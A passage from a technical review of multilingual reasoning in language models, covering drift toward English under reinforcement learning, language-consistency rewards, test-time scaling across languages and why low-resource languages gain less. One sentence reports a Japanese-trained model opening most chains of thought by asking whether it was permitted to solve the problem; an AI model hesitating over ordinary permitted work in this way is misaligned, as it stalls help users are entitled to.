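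Harder problems may instead lead a model to try English more often. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B kept to the question's language less as PolyMath problems got harder, in languages including French, Swahili and Telugu. The Korean experiment can't show whether difficulty had this effect, because adding harder problems also increased the number of problems. A run with 7,000 extra easy problems would have separated the effect of difficulty from the effect of quantity.

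In a Greek experiment, a model with little reason to switch to English kept reasoning in Greek after reinforcement learning. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, started with a Qwen model that reasoned in Greek in none of 1,000 attempts at Greek questions. SFT on Greek reasoning raised the figure to 98.0%. After GRPO with rewards for correct answers, the right format and finishing on time, but none for language, it was 98.2%.

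The formula predicts this if English attempts are rare and no more successful than Greek ones. Both conditions seem to have held. In a controlled comparison with a fine-tuned model, the reasoning language changed accuracy by only 1.4 points, well within the range of chance. The GRPO run had only 16,000 rollouts, so longer training might still have produced some drift.

### Rewards for keeping the language

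Nothing in a reward for correct answers protects the question language. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove a general version of this. For a question x with the correct answer y, the expected reward is the model's total probability of reaching y through any chain of thought z:

π(y | x) = Σ_z π(y | x, z) × π(z | x)

A model can replace all its Ukrainian chains of thought with English ones without lowering the expected reward, as long as the total probability of chains that end in a correct answer stays the same. SFT also trains the model on the text of the reasoning, and the proof sets a finite limit on how far that training can move the model from human language. This fits the Korean results, where SFT kept 94% to 97% of the words Korean.

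The proof shows that RLVR permits drift, but not that drift will happen or lead to English. Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting drift limits the highest reward a model can reach, and they suggest that this may explain why language rewards lower accuracy. This argument is weak for Ukrainian because their measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning. A model that wrote perfect Ukrainian but was far surer of the right answers than people are would count as having drifted. They also doubt that switching languages counts as drift in their sense, since bilingual people do it too.

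The usual remedy is a language-consistency reward, which DeepSeek used after an earlier model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* defines it as a fraction:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

The team added this reward directly to the others, so a response with a wrong answer could still earn it. If a correct answer earns one point, a chain of thought entirely in the target language earns one point too, which matches the equal weights in the worked example.

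In DeepSeek's test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the reward left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered programming scores. DeepSeek accepted the drop because people preferred the more readable text. The effect on scores may have been small because DeepSeek optimised the model for English and Chinese, which also made up most of its pretraining text. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that the finished model may still reason in English about questions in other languages.

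Later teams changed how the reward treats wrong answers and answers in the wrong language. Dobler and colleagues gave their half-point bonus only for correct answers, and reasoning in the training language lowered scores by an average of 1.3 to 4.1 points, depending on the model. *R3S* (2026) describes a stricter scheme, in which a correct answer earns 1 point if the reasoning is in the target language and nothing otherwise. A wrong answer in the target language earns 0.1. In the worked example, this scheme would make the sum for Ukrainian +1.48.

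Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Natively*, went further and gave a reward of −1 to any response not wholly in the question language. Their models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, reached nearly 100% language consistency and also became more accurate, so keeping to the question language doesn't rule out an overall gain. But these improvements can't be attributed to the language reward alone, because the team had first trained the models on about 20,000 correct solutions from a stronger DeepSeek model and also rewarded them for following the steps of their own English solutions.

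Such a reward doesn't work if the model never produces reasoning in the desired language. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, Jinnai (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a short round of SFT on Japanese reasoning, then rewarded it for reasoning in Japanese. After 15,000 GRPO steps, Japanese appeared in only 6 of 192 chains of thought, all for tasks that explicitly requested Japanese output. A version of the model with extra pretraining on Japanese text switched completely to Japanese reasoning within a few hundred steps. It stayed competitive with English-reasoning models on most English tests but did worse on several Japanese ones.

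### What it costs to keep Ukrainian

Park and colleagues tried several ways to stop Llama's drift in Ukrainian. Two were rewards worth up to half a point, which wrong answers could also earn. Others made English attempts rarer during training by discarding them or making the sampling less random. The table shows the results in per cent, with a dash where the team gave no MATH500 result.

| Training | GSM8K accuracy | Ukrainian words | MATH500 accuracy |
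|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8 | 82.9 or 97.9 | 35.6 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 70.9 | 0.3 | 47.6 |
| Added reward for the share of Ukrainian words | 62.5 | 81.6 | – |
| Added bonus for at least half Ukrainian words | 62.1 | 85.0 | – |
| Discarding rollouts at least half in English | 63.8 | 88.0 | – |
| Sampling temperature lowered from 1.0 to 0.8 | 65.6 | 81.2 | 37.4 |
| Sampling only from the likeliest tokens (top-p 0.8) | 64.2 | 81.9 | 35.8 |
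| Ukrainian, Korean, Chinese and English problems | 63.5 | 79.6 | 33.2 |

All six remedies kept about 80% or more of the words in Ukrainian but lowered GSM8K accuracy by 5 to 9 points. The half-point rewards worked here, although a similar bonus failed in the worked example. Llama's English lead before training was about 26 points, well below the 50 points at which such a bonus stops working.

Lowering the temperature prevented the switch to English without changing the reward. This supports the view that the drift begins when a model happens to produce a solution in English and succeeds. It isn't proof, because making sampling less random also changes which solutions the model samples within each language.

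With these remedies, the model still gained 8 to 12 points on GSM8K, roughly half to two thirds of its original gain, so that part of the improvement didn't depend on switching to English. On MATH500, the remedies with reported results removed nearly all of the 12-point gain, and training on four languages left the model's score slightly lower than before training. English reasoning seems to have mattered much more for the harder problems in MATH500.

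These figures come from single training runs. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos repeated one SFT run with different random seeds, its score varied by 7.7 points, so the differences between the remedies are too small to rank them. There is stronger evidence that the remedies lower scores overall, because all six scored below both runs in which Llama switched to English. In the second of those runs, the team added only Korean problems to the Ukrainian ones, and the model reached 72.1% with no Ukrainian left in its reasoning.

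### What a user loses

Users can't check reasoning they can't read. One of Park and colleagues' models was asked in Japanese about a vase with four roses and seven more dahlias than roses. It reasoned in English and called the dahlias daisies, but still correctly counted 15 flowers. A user who reads only Japanese would not have noticed the mistranslation. If the answer had been wrong, that user could not have told whether the model had misread the question or made an arithmetic mistake. A student would also have been unable to follow the worked solution, which may have been the reason for asking.

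Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, argue that reasoning users can't read can undermine trust even when the answer is right. They tried to prevent such reasoning without more training by starting the model's chain of thought with a sentence in the requested language. With a distilled DeepSeek model of 32 billion parameters, this raised the share of reasoning in that language from 46% to 98% on AIME problems, but lowered accuracy from 26% to 17%. Accuracy didn't fall on the easier MGSM problems.

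Translating the English reasoning afterwards would leave the answer unchanged. Kirouane and Petrocheilos did not test this as an alternative to training, but when they had chains of thought translated for their training data, the translations came back as tidy summaries. A summary may be enough for a student, but it can leave out the false start or misreading that someone checking the model needs to see. Park and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the model reasons internally and then gives a short explanation in the user's language, but that explanation could have the same problem.

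Reasoning in the right language may not be very useful either. Jinnai's Japanese model began 84.8% of its chains of thought by asking whether it was permitted to solve the problem. Kirouane and Petrocheilos mostly measured whether the reasoning used Greek letters, and nobody judged whether a Greek reader could follow it. They hypothesize that users could audit such reasoning.

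## How do the length and language of a model's reasoning affect its answers?

Longer reasoning usually improves how well models do mathematics in many languages, though two teams reached opposite conclusions in 2025 about how far this holds outside English. English is usually the safest language to reason in, especially when the question is in a low-resource language. But neither longer reasoning nor reasoning in English closes the gap for Swahili and Telugu. Researchers have tested every combination of question language and reasoning language in only one model, and in that model the question language mattered more.

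### Three ways to spend more computation

Test-time scaling means using more computation on each question after training. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning*, tried three forms of it on MCLM, their set of competition problems. Two of MCLM's four parts cover all 55 languages, using GPT-4o translations of 100 problems from MATH500 and the 30 from the 2024 AIME. The other two parts contain Olympiad problems that people wrote or translated, one in 38 languages and the other in 11.

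In outcome reward modelling, the model writes two, four or eight complete solutions. A separate reward model with 72 billion parameters scores each one, and the final answer comes from the highest-scoring solution. In process reward modelling, the model writes several possible continuations of 128 tokens at each step, and the next step starts from the one the reward model scores highest.

Budget forcing needs no reward model. If the chain of thought reaches 90% of its thinking budget, the researchers cut it off and add "The final answer is". If it ends early, they add "Wait..." and the model keeps reasoning.

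The team tried to give each method the same amount of computation. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a chain of 2,048 tokens takes a model with 1.5 billion parameters about 6 trillion operations. By the team's estimate, writing and scoring two solutions of 921 tokens takes the same amount. On that basis, no method had a clear advantage. But the estimate counts only two tokens per solution for the reward model, which has to process the whole solution. If all the tokens are counted, the scoring takes more than 40 times as much computation as the single long chain. Budget forcing therefore needs much less computation relative to scoring than the comparison suggests, although this doesn't affect the comparison between languages.

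In English, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's AIME score rose from 5 correct answers to 8 and then 11 out of 30 as it wrote more solutions for a reward model to choose from. In the other languages, extra solutions made little difference on AIME and sometimes lowered the score, though they helped on the easier MATH500 problems. The team suggests that the model rarely wrote a good solution to a hard problem in those languages, so the reward model had nothing better to choose.

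Budget forcing showed the same pattern when the team tested it on its own model, MR1-1.5B. Raising the thinking budget from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens increased accuracy on AIME by 20 points in English but by an average of only 1.94 points in the other languages, and accuracy fell in Latvian and Romanian. The English gain amounts to six problems, some of which could be due to chance. The average for the other 54 languages is less affected by chance because it covers 1,620 answers, about 31 more of which were correct with the larger budget.

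Translation errors may have reduced the gains outside English. The original problems were in English, and the team checked only that the translations kept the same answers and equations. But GPT-4o's draft translations for PolyMath had many content errors in Swahili and hardly any in French, so translation errors are unlikely to explain the small average gain across 54 languages.

Poor reasoning in the other languages may not be the cause either. The team trained MR1 on questions and solutions in 14 languages, but kept the chains of thought in English. If MR1 also reasoned in English during the test, misreading the questions is a more likely cause.

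Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model solves the same problems in every language. Son and colleagues measured this with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that researchers normally use to check whether several people sort the same items in the same way. Here each language takes the place of a person, and each problem counts as solved or unsolved:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

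Suppose a model solves five of ten problems in German and five in Korean, including four that it solves in both languages. It also fails four problems in both, so the observed agreement is 0.8. Chance alone would give 0.5, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. If the model solved exactly the same five problems in both languages, kappa would be 1.

In a test of process reward modelling in 14 languages, average accuracy rose steadily with more computation, but kappa, which measures consistency across languages, showed no clear trend. The paper reporting the test concludes that more computation often makes models less consistent, which is a stronger claim than this result supports.

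### Why the two teams disagreed

*Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (Yong et al., 2025) reports much larger gains. It tests the s1 models, which are Qwen2.5 instruct models after supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 English math and science problems with long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. Because these models learned by imitating the solutions, the results are evidence about training on English reasoning, not directly about reinforcement learning.

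On MGSM without the English questions, increasing the thinking budget from 500 to 8,000 tokens raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score by 9.4 points. Models with 3 billion parameters or more gained consistently, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model gained only 1.8 points.

Model size explains part of the disagreement. Both teams found that models with 1.5 billion parameters gained just under two points outside English. Son and colleagues had said that models with 70 billion parameters or more might behave differently. Yong and colleagues argue that the threshold is much lower, at 3 billion.

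The token budgets also differed. The 14-billion-parameter s1 model used about 1,900 tokens per MGSM question on average, so a limit of 500 must have cut off many solutions. Much of the 9.4-point gain probably came from letting the model finish. Adding "Wait" once to make it continue after it had finished raised its average accuracy only from 80.9% to 81.0%. Son and colleagues' smallest budget was 2,048 tokens, which would already be enough for a typical MGSM question.

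Separating the effect of model size from that of problem difficulty requires testing larger models on AIME. Bajpai and Chakraborty (2025), in *Multilingual Test-Time Scaling via Initial Thought Transfer*, did this with two R1-distilled models, which were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. One was a 7-billion-parameter model based on Qwen, and the other an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama. They tested both on the 2025 AIME in six languages and recorded each model's current answer after every 32 tokens. They report that both models gained more from longer reasoning in English, German, Italian and Portuguese than in Vietnamese and Tagalog.

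The published accuracies for the Qwen-based model are less clear. Between 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, its AIME accuracy rose by an average of 2.4 points in the four high-resource languages and 4.4 points in Vietnamese and Tagalog. In English it rose by only 1.4 points. The model is more than twice as large as the supposed 3-billion-parameter threshold, yet it gained little from the extra tokens in any language group. The threshold seems to apply to school problems, not to mathematics in general.

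The Llama-based model gained more steadily, but it also switched to English partway through its reasoning more often, particularly in Vietnamese and Tagalog. Some of its improvement may have come from switching.

Bajpai and Chakraborty also noticed that the first lines of reasoning varied more in Vietnamese and Tagalog, and differed more from the English ones. They fine-tuned the Qwen-based model on only the first 32 tokens of its own English attempts, using 100 attempts per question. At 8,000 tokens, its accuracy rose from 17.8% to 34.4% in English and from 10.9% to 34.9% in Tagalog. But these openings came from attempts at the test questions, so the gains might not carry over to new problems. A variant that used openings in four languages scored zero in German at the same length, which suggests the method is unstable.

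Longer reasoning budgets generally improved results in *Crosslingual On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026), but more reliably in larger models. The paper tested budgets of 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens on school problems in 17 African languages, and counted a problem as solved if the model got it right at least once in 12 attempts. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B gained less from longer budgets, and after GRPO training its results were erratic at 2,048 tokens.

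### Imitation training and low-resource languages

A model's earlier training can matter more than its size. The table shows the MGSM accuracy, in per cent, that Yong and colleagues reported for an instruct model, the s1 model made from it, and two R1-distilled models.

| Question language | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | s1-14B | R1-distilled, 14B | R1-distilled, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 82.0 | 92.8 | 83.6 | 85.2 |
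| French | 67.6 | 85.2 | 74.4 | 79.6 |
| Thai | 78.8 | 85.2 | 74.8 | 82.4 |
| Bengali | 74.0 | 82.0 | 66.0 | 77.6 |
| Swahili | 40.4 | 55.6 | 22.4 | 38.0 |
| Telugu | 50.8 | 59.6 | 22.4 | 14.4 |
| Average of 11 languages | 70.9 | 80.9 | 67.4 | 72.7 |

The s1 model improved in every language, and its largest gains in points were in French and Swahili. Some of the French gain may be due to the marking errors that Peter and colleagues found, since these errors are rarer in English, which the s1 model mostly writes in.

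The R1-distilled models did very badly in Swahili and Telugu. Yong and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material destroys earlier abilities. DeepSeek had trained these models on 800,000 examples in English and Chinese, compared with 1,000 for s1. This explanation is plausible and fits the losses that Yang and colleagues found after SFT on English. But nobody varied the number of examples alone, so the table can't show how many it takes to cause forgetting. The larger distilled model did even worse in Telugu than the smaller one, so having more parameters did not help.

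### Reading the question and reasoning about it

The s1 models reasoned mainly in English about questions in other languages. In the chains of thought for Japanese, Russian, Thai and Chinese questions, at least 92.5% of sentences were entirely in English. When the models used the question's language, they mostly quoted words from the question and discussed what those words meant, a pattern Yong and colleagues call quote-and-think.

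One Japanese question asked how many rolls of fibre a robe needs, given two rolls of blue and half as much white. The model quoted the phrase about the white fibre and worked out that "half" referred to the blue. It then considered how a different Japanese wording would have changed the answer, and correctly answered three rolls. The team takes this as evidence that the model understands the Japanese sentence and doesn't just translate it first. But quoting was fairly rare, and no experiment tested whether accuracy fell when the model was prevented from quoting.

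The same team then tested the 14-billion-parameter model on every combination of question language and reasoning language among MGSM's eleven languages. To make the model reason in a given language, they wrote the instructions in that language and began its chain of thought with a sentence in it. The table below shows some of the results, in per cent.

| Question language | English reasoning | French reasoning | Chinese reasoning | Telugu reasoning | Swahili reasoning |
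|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 94.4 | 94.8 | 96.8 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| French | 88.4 | 88.0 | 88.0 | 77.6 | 72.8 |
| Thai | 89.2 | 91.2 | 88.8 | 69.2 | 66.4 |
| Telugu | 60.0 | 60.0 | 52.8 | 54.4 | 34.8 |
| Swahili | 59.6 | 55.6 | 52.0 | 32.4 | 44.4 |

When both the question and the reasoning were in Swahili, the model solved 44.4% of the problems, 50 points below its English score. Switching only the reasoning to English raised accuracy by 15.2 points, while switching only the question raised it by 39.6 points. For Telugu, switching the reasoning added 5.6 points and switching the question added 29.6. The model could therefore reason fairly well in Swahili and Telugu when the question was in English, and its main difficulty was with questions written in those languages.

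Translating the question can help even if the model then reasons in a language other than English. With French reasoning, accuracy was 55.6% on Swahili questions and 88.0% on the French versions. (The paper's text gives 59.6% and 90.8%, which belong to other cells of the grid.)

Reasoning in English had the highest average score, 84.4%, but French (83.7%) and German (83.2%) were too close to establish a ranking. On English questions, reasoning in Chinese scored 2.4 points higher than reasoning in English, but that is a difference of only six answers, and the highest of eleven scores is often partly due to chance.

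Larger models lost less accuracy when they had to reason in the language of the question. For Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai together, accuracy fell by 9.2 points in the 7-billion-parameter s1 model and 7.4 points in the 32-billion-parameter one. For the seven high-resource languages, including English, it fell by 2.4 and 0.7 points, respectively.

### How much of a reinforcement-learning gain depends on language

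The s1 results are about imitation, but Qi and colleagues tested models that allow a more direct comparison with reinforcement learning. The Skywork-OR1 models are R1-distilled models that their developers trained further with reinforcement learning. Qi's team asked both the R1-distilled and the Skywork-OR1 models to reason in particular languages, with and without an opening sentence in the requested language. The table shows average percentage accuracy across eleven languages.

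| Model | AIME, instruction only | AIME, opening sentence added | MGSM, instruction only | MGSM, opening sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled, 7B | 17.4 | 8.3 | 50.5 | 48.9 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 31.2 | 17.2 | 57.3 | 51.7 |
| R1-distilled, 32B | 25.5 | 17.0 | 70.2 | 71.7 |
| Skywork-OR1, 32B | 44.8 | 29.6 | 75.4 | 71.9 |

When given only an instruction, the 32-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 19.3 points higher on AIME than the distilled model. With the opening sentence, which almost always made the models use the requested language, its lead fell to 12.6 points. Between the 7-billion-parameter models, the lead fell from 13.8 points to 8.9. At both sizes, about two thirds of the gain on AIME remained when the models rarely used another language. On MGSM, the larger model's lead shrank from 5.2 points to 0.2.

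Before the opening sentence was added, the Skywork models also followed the language instruction less often than the distilled ones. On AIME, the 32-billion-parameter Skywork model followed it in 33% of cases, compared with 46% for the distilled model of the same size. This difference is expected given the drift during reinforcement learning.

When instructed to reason in French, the 32-billion-parameter distilled model nearly always used English, but when instructed to reason in Japanese, it mostly used Chinese. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter distilled model on as few as 100 examples in a language made it more likely to reason in that language when instructed to, though its accuracy still fell.

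Forcing a model to reason in a given language can seem to work better than it does if some responses use English instead and benefit from it. *ExpLang* (2026) therefore reports accuracy twice, once excluding these non-compliant responses and once counting them all as wrong. Its main experiment let the model choose its reasoning language during reinforcement learning. This produced larger gains than English-only training with the same computation, so English may not be the best choice for every problem.

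Tests of larger models in 2026 still mostly favour English. *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, compared English prompts that asked for English reasoning with fully translated prompts that asked for reasoning in the local language. The English prompts did as well or better throughout, with a smaller difference in mathematics than in science. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores changed least. The instructions and the reasoning changed language together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

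*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) found that Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models reasoned mostly in English on a translated version of the 2024 AIME. When a model did reason in the language of the question, its scores were no better.

### Token costs and token limits

Reasoning in a low-resource language also tends to take more computation. In the 14-billion-parameter s1 model, chains of thought in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu often exceeded 3,000 tokens, and reasoning in Swahili took about 3.5 times as much computation as reasoning in French. Yong and colleagues think tokenisation is very likely the cause. A tokeniser splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and it usually needs more pieces for a language that was rare in the text used to build that vocabulary.

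Tokenisation probably explains only part of the ratio of 3.5 between Swahili and French. In *Mind the Cap*, Goyal and Ray (2026) counted the tokens in 1,012 sentences that exist in several languages. With Qwen3's tokeniser, the Swahili versions needed only 1.94 times as many tokens as the English ones, compared with 1.56 times for German and 2.55 times for Thai.

Some Swahili responses also fail to stop. When Qwen3-8B reasoned in Swahili with its thinking mode turned off, half of the answers it gave came within 206 tokens, sooner than in German or Thai. But 10.6% of the responses ran to the limit of 4,096 tokens, and a quarter never gave an answer the program could read. An average token count therefore reflects both the extra tokens each Swahili sentence needs and the responses that ran to the limit.

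Son and colleagues tested 55 languages and found that responses were not generally longer in low-resource ones. Their models wrote shorter solutions to competition problems, where formulas may make up more of the text and take up about the same space in any language.

Token limits can distort comparisons between languages. Goyal and Ray had Qwen3-8B solve MGSM problems both by reasoning in the language of the question and by translating the question into English and solving it in English. The table shows how many points higher the translation method scored at different token limits.

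| Limit on the response (tokens) | German | Thai | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | −1.4 | 0.8 | −8.1 |
| 256 | 10.3 | 41.6 | 5.0 |
| 512 | 11.0 | 48.4 | 22.8 |
| 1,024 | 9.4 | 40.8 | 23.4 |
| 4,096 | 9.4 | 40.6 | 23.3 |

With a limit of 128 tokens, translating first looks worse in Swahili because the model has barely finished the translation. Reasoning in Thai scores only 6.2% with a limit of 256 tokens, but raising the limit to 652 to match Thai's higher token count adds 38.9 points. Raising the limit beyond 1,024 tokens makes almost no difference, so the limit does not explain the remaining gaps.

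Those gaps reflect more than reasoning ability. The two methods differ in the language of both the prompt and the reasoning, and the grading program gave no credit for answers in the wrong format. The token limit stated in the prompt also affected accuracy. With an actual limit of 2,048 tokens, Qwen3-8B solved 63.2% of the Thai problems when the prompt stated a limit of 128 and 58.1% when it stated the actual limit.

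Kirouane and Petrocheilos argue that a length limit in words is fairer than one in tokens, because it doesn't penalise a language for how the tokeniser splits it. But word counts aren't equivalent across languages either. Swahili often puts into one word what English says in several, and Thai doesn't put spaces between words, which makes them harder to count. Reporting accuracy at several limits, as Goyal and Ray recommend, avoids choosing a unit.

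### Choosing among answers in several languages

A system can solve a problem in several languages and choose the best answer. In *Best-of-L*, Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model to recognise correct solutions to school problems in eight languages. They compared eight solutions in one language with one solution in each of the eight languages.

Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.2% accuracy on MGSM with one solution per question. Choosing among eight solutions in the same language raised the average to 81.3%, and choosing across languages raised it to 92.4%. If a correct solution had always been chosen when there was one, the averages would have been 87.2% and 96.4%, so the model sometimes solved a problem in one language that it failed in another.

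This comparison favors the method, however. To produce solutions in eight languages, the team used MGSM's human translations of each question, including the English original, which someone asking a question in Thai would not have. Compared with the fairer baseline of writing all the solutions in English, the method's advantage was small. Choosing across languages did better when the model wrote only a few solutions, but the gap shrank as the number grew, and with eight solutions English alone did better.

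Including English usually helped, though some groups of languages without it beat some groups with it. The experiment doesn't show whether the method would help low-resource languages, because the team excluded Swahili, Telugu and Bengali, saying that current models, including its own reward model, did poorly in them.

### Questions about culture

Longer reasoning was much less useful outside mathematics and science. On a translated test of general knowledge, raising the s1 models' budget from 500 to 8,000 tokens improved accuracy by 11.5 points in science and related subjects, but by only 3.2 points in business, the largest gain in any other field. In medicine, accuracy rose from 73.0% to 73.8% at 4,000 tokens and then fell to 71.0% at 8,000.

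Yong and colleagues also tested the s1 models on English questions about food customs around the world and Indonesian questions about everyday causes and effects. Longer reasoning made the answers to the food questions substantially worse and did not improve the Indonesian ones. Reasoning in the language of the question gave small and inconsistent gains on the general-knowledge test. The s1 models were trained only on mathematics and science, so training on other subjects might change these results. But a model that doesn't know a custom is unlikely to work it out by reasoning for longer in any language.

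## Why do low-resource languages gain less?

Low-resource languages seem to gain less mainly because models misread the questions. Training on English problems can make a model better at mathematics, but that doesn't help with a Swahili question it has misunderstood. Two other causes matter in narrower circumstances. Models often reason badly in a low-resource language, which greatly lowers their accuracy on hard problems unless they switch to English. And if the training problems are in a low-resource language, a model may solve too few of them to learn much from GRPO.

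### Separating misreading from bad reasoning

*Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (Kang, Hwang et al., 2025) divides a model's work into understanding the question, reasoning about it, and writing the final response. It tests four Qwen3 models and GPT OSS 20B in ten languages, mostly on the three lowest difficulty levels of PolyMath. The models reasoned mainly in English, whatever language the question was in.

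To remove misunderstandings, the team began each chain of thought with "I understand the question as", followed by the test's own English version of the question. To remove errors in the final response, they took the answer from the chain of thought instead. They could not correct the reasoning directly, so they attributed the rest of the gap to it.

The two changes can overlap, so the team averaged the effect of each one on its own and its effect when the other was already in place:

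points lost to misreading = ½ × [(English supplied − neither) + (both − answer from chain of thought)]

Qwen3-4B scored 29.3% on Swahili school problems. Its score rose to 88.0% when it was supplied with the English, to 31.7% when the answer was taken from its chain of thought, and to 90.1% with both changes. Misreading therefore accounted for about 58.6 of the 67.2 points separating Swahili from English, or 87%. Errors in the final response accounted for about 2 points, leaving about 6 for reasoning.

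The table shows Qwen3-4B's accuracy on these problems in per cent. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores with the same formula.

| Question language | Question alone | English supplied | Gap to English (points) | Share of gap from misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 88.0 | 89.6 | 8.5 | 22% |
| Japanese | 85.3 | 91.5 | 11.2 | 55% |
| Thai | 85.1 | 92.0 | 11.4 | 62% |
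| Bengali | 83.2 | 94.4 | 13.3 | 85% |
| Telugu | 69.9 | 87.7 | 26.6 | 68% |
| Swahili | 29.3 | 88.0 | 67.2 | 87% |

Across the nine languages other than English, misreading accounts for about 71% of the total gap, or 59% without Swahili. Repeating the question doesn't explain the improvement, because repeating it in English lowered the score slightly, from 96.5% to 95.2%.

The share attributed to reasoning is less certain because it includes anything the two changes failed to fix. This share makes up most of the German gap, but PolyMath's low level reuses MGSM questions, some of which have faulty German translations. A model given a correct English version beside a faulty German one may still follow the German version.

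Harder problems provide further evidence of misreading. Qwen3-4B solved 29.3% of the low-level (school) problems in Swahili but 45.6% of the harder, medium-level ones, while its English score fell from 96.5% to 74.7%. The model apparently did better on the medium-level problems in Swahili because they contain less ordinary language. Kang and colleagues found that ordinary language makes up 88% of the text at the low level but only 46% at the medium level, where formulas take up much of the rest.

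One medium-level question asked for a fraction whose decimal expansion contains the digits 2, 5 and 1 in a row. Qwen3-4B interpreted the Swahili word for "digits" as the length of a repeating pattern, and used its chain of thought trying to work out how a decimal could have periods of 2, 5 and 1.

Larger Qwen3 models misread Swahili much less often, as their scores on the school problems show.

| Model | English question (%) | Swahili question (%) | Swahili question, English supplied (%) |
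|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1 | 7.2 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.5 | 29.3 | 88.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.3 | 61.3 | 93.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 95.2 | 73.3 | 92.0 |
| GPT OSS 20B | 96.0 | 78.7 | 88.8 |

Across ten languages and five models, the quality of a model's translations into English correlated strongly with how close it came to its best score (r = 0.95). That fits the misreading explanation, though more pretraining text in a language could improve both translation and scores.

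### Translating only the misread questions

A system that could detect when it had misread a question could translate the question and try again. To train and test detectors, Kang and colleagues labelled a question as misread if the model failed it on the first attempt but solved it when given the English version. They labelled it as understood if the model solved it on the first attempt, and left out questions it failed both times. Some labels must be wrong, because a model can also succeed on a second attempt by luck.

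The best detectors were trained on labelled examples. One was a small network that took the model's hidden state at the end of its chain of thought, and another was a fine-tuned language model that read the question and the chain of thought. The team scored detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of misread questions caught and the share of understood questions passed. For Qwen3-4B on school problems, both scored about 85%. GPT-4.1-mini, reading the chain of thought without special training, scored 72%. Guessing from how often Qwen3-4B misread each language gave 66%, and asking it whether it had understood gave 62%. Detection was harder for GPT OSS 20B, where the best score was 75%.

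In selective translation, GPT-4.1 translates each question the detector flags, and the model restarts with the translation at the beginning of its chain of thought. Translating 19% of the questions this way raised Qwen3-4B's average on the school problems from 81.1% to 88.0%, and translating all of them raised it to 89.4%. Scores rose from 29.3% to 81.3% in Swahili, from 69.9% to 77.1% in Telugu, and from 83.2% to 86.7% in Bengali.

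The detector may not have been necessary for this result. It flagged 86% of the Swahili questions, and Swahili accounted for about three quarters of the average gain. By the team's figures, translating all the Swahili and Telugu questions and no others, 20% of the total, would have given an average of 87.8%. A detector should be more useful when a model misreads only some questions in a language. With GPT OSS 20B, selective translation averaged 88.9%, compared with 88.0% for no translation. Translating everything lowered scores in several languages and averaged 87.9%.

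### Reasoning in the language of the question

Kang and colleagues' results apply to models that reason in English. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (Barua, Eisape and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning in English with reasoning in the question's language. The study covered nine languages besides English, including Marathi, Telugu and Swahili, using machine translations of MATH-500 and two years of AIME problems. If a model always reasons in English, the drop in accuracy from English questions to Swahili ones measures how much worse it understands Swahili. Any further drop when it reasons in Swahili comes from the change in reasoning language.

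The team first compared R1-distilled models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. When reasoning in English, larger models came close to their English AIME scores in most languages, but not in Marathi, Telugu or Swahili. Scores were much lower when the models reasoned in the question's language. Even the largest model did no better in any of the nine languages than the 7-billion-parameter model did in English, and its scores in the three low-resource languages stayed near zero.

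To study pretraining, they fine-tuned four base models on the same 20,000 English reasoning examples. The table shows MATH-500 accuracy in per cent.

| Base model | English | Nine languages, English reasoning | Nine languages, own-language reasoning | Swahili, English reasoning | Swahili, Swahili reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.2 | 80.4 | 32.3 | 50.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 92.2 | 81.4 | 12.6 | 45.0 | 0.2 |
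| Qwen3-8B-Base | 94.6 | 90.4 | 62.0 | 71.4 | 21.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.6 | 74.4 | 39.7 | 67.0 | 40.4 |

Qwen3-8B-Base scored 23 points lower when the question was in Swahili, and another 50 points lower when it also reasoned in Swahili. In Telugu the drops were 4 and 60 points. Barua and colleagues contrast this with earlier findings on short chains of thought, where most of the gap came from understanding the question, and they attribute the difference to the length of the reasoning. Reasoning length may also explain why the question language mattered more in Yong and colleagues' test on school problems, which usually need less reasoning.

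Qwen2.5-Math-7B is Qwen2.5-7B with extra pretraining on mathematical text in English and Chinese. The extra pretraining slightly improved the model's average score when it reasoned in English but badly damaged its reasoning in other languages. Even in Chinese, accuracy fell from 76.2% to 39.8%. Qwen3 and Gemma 3, whose pretraining covered more than 100 languages, kept a larger share of their English scores than either Qwen2.5 model. The models also differ in size and design, so the number of languages may not be the only reason.

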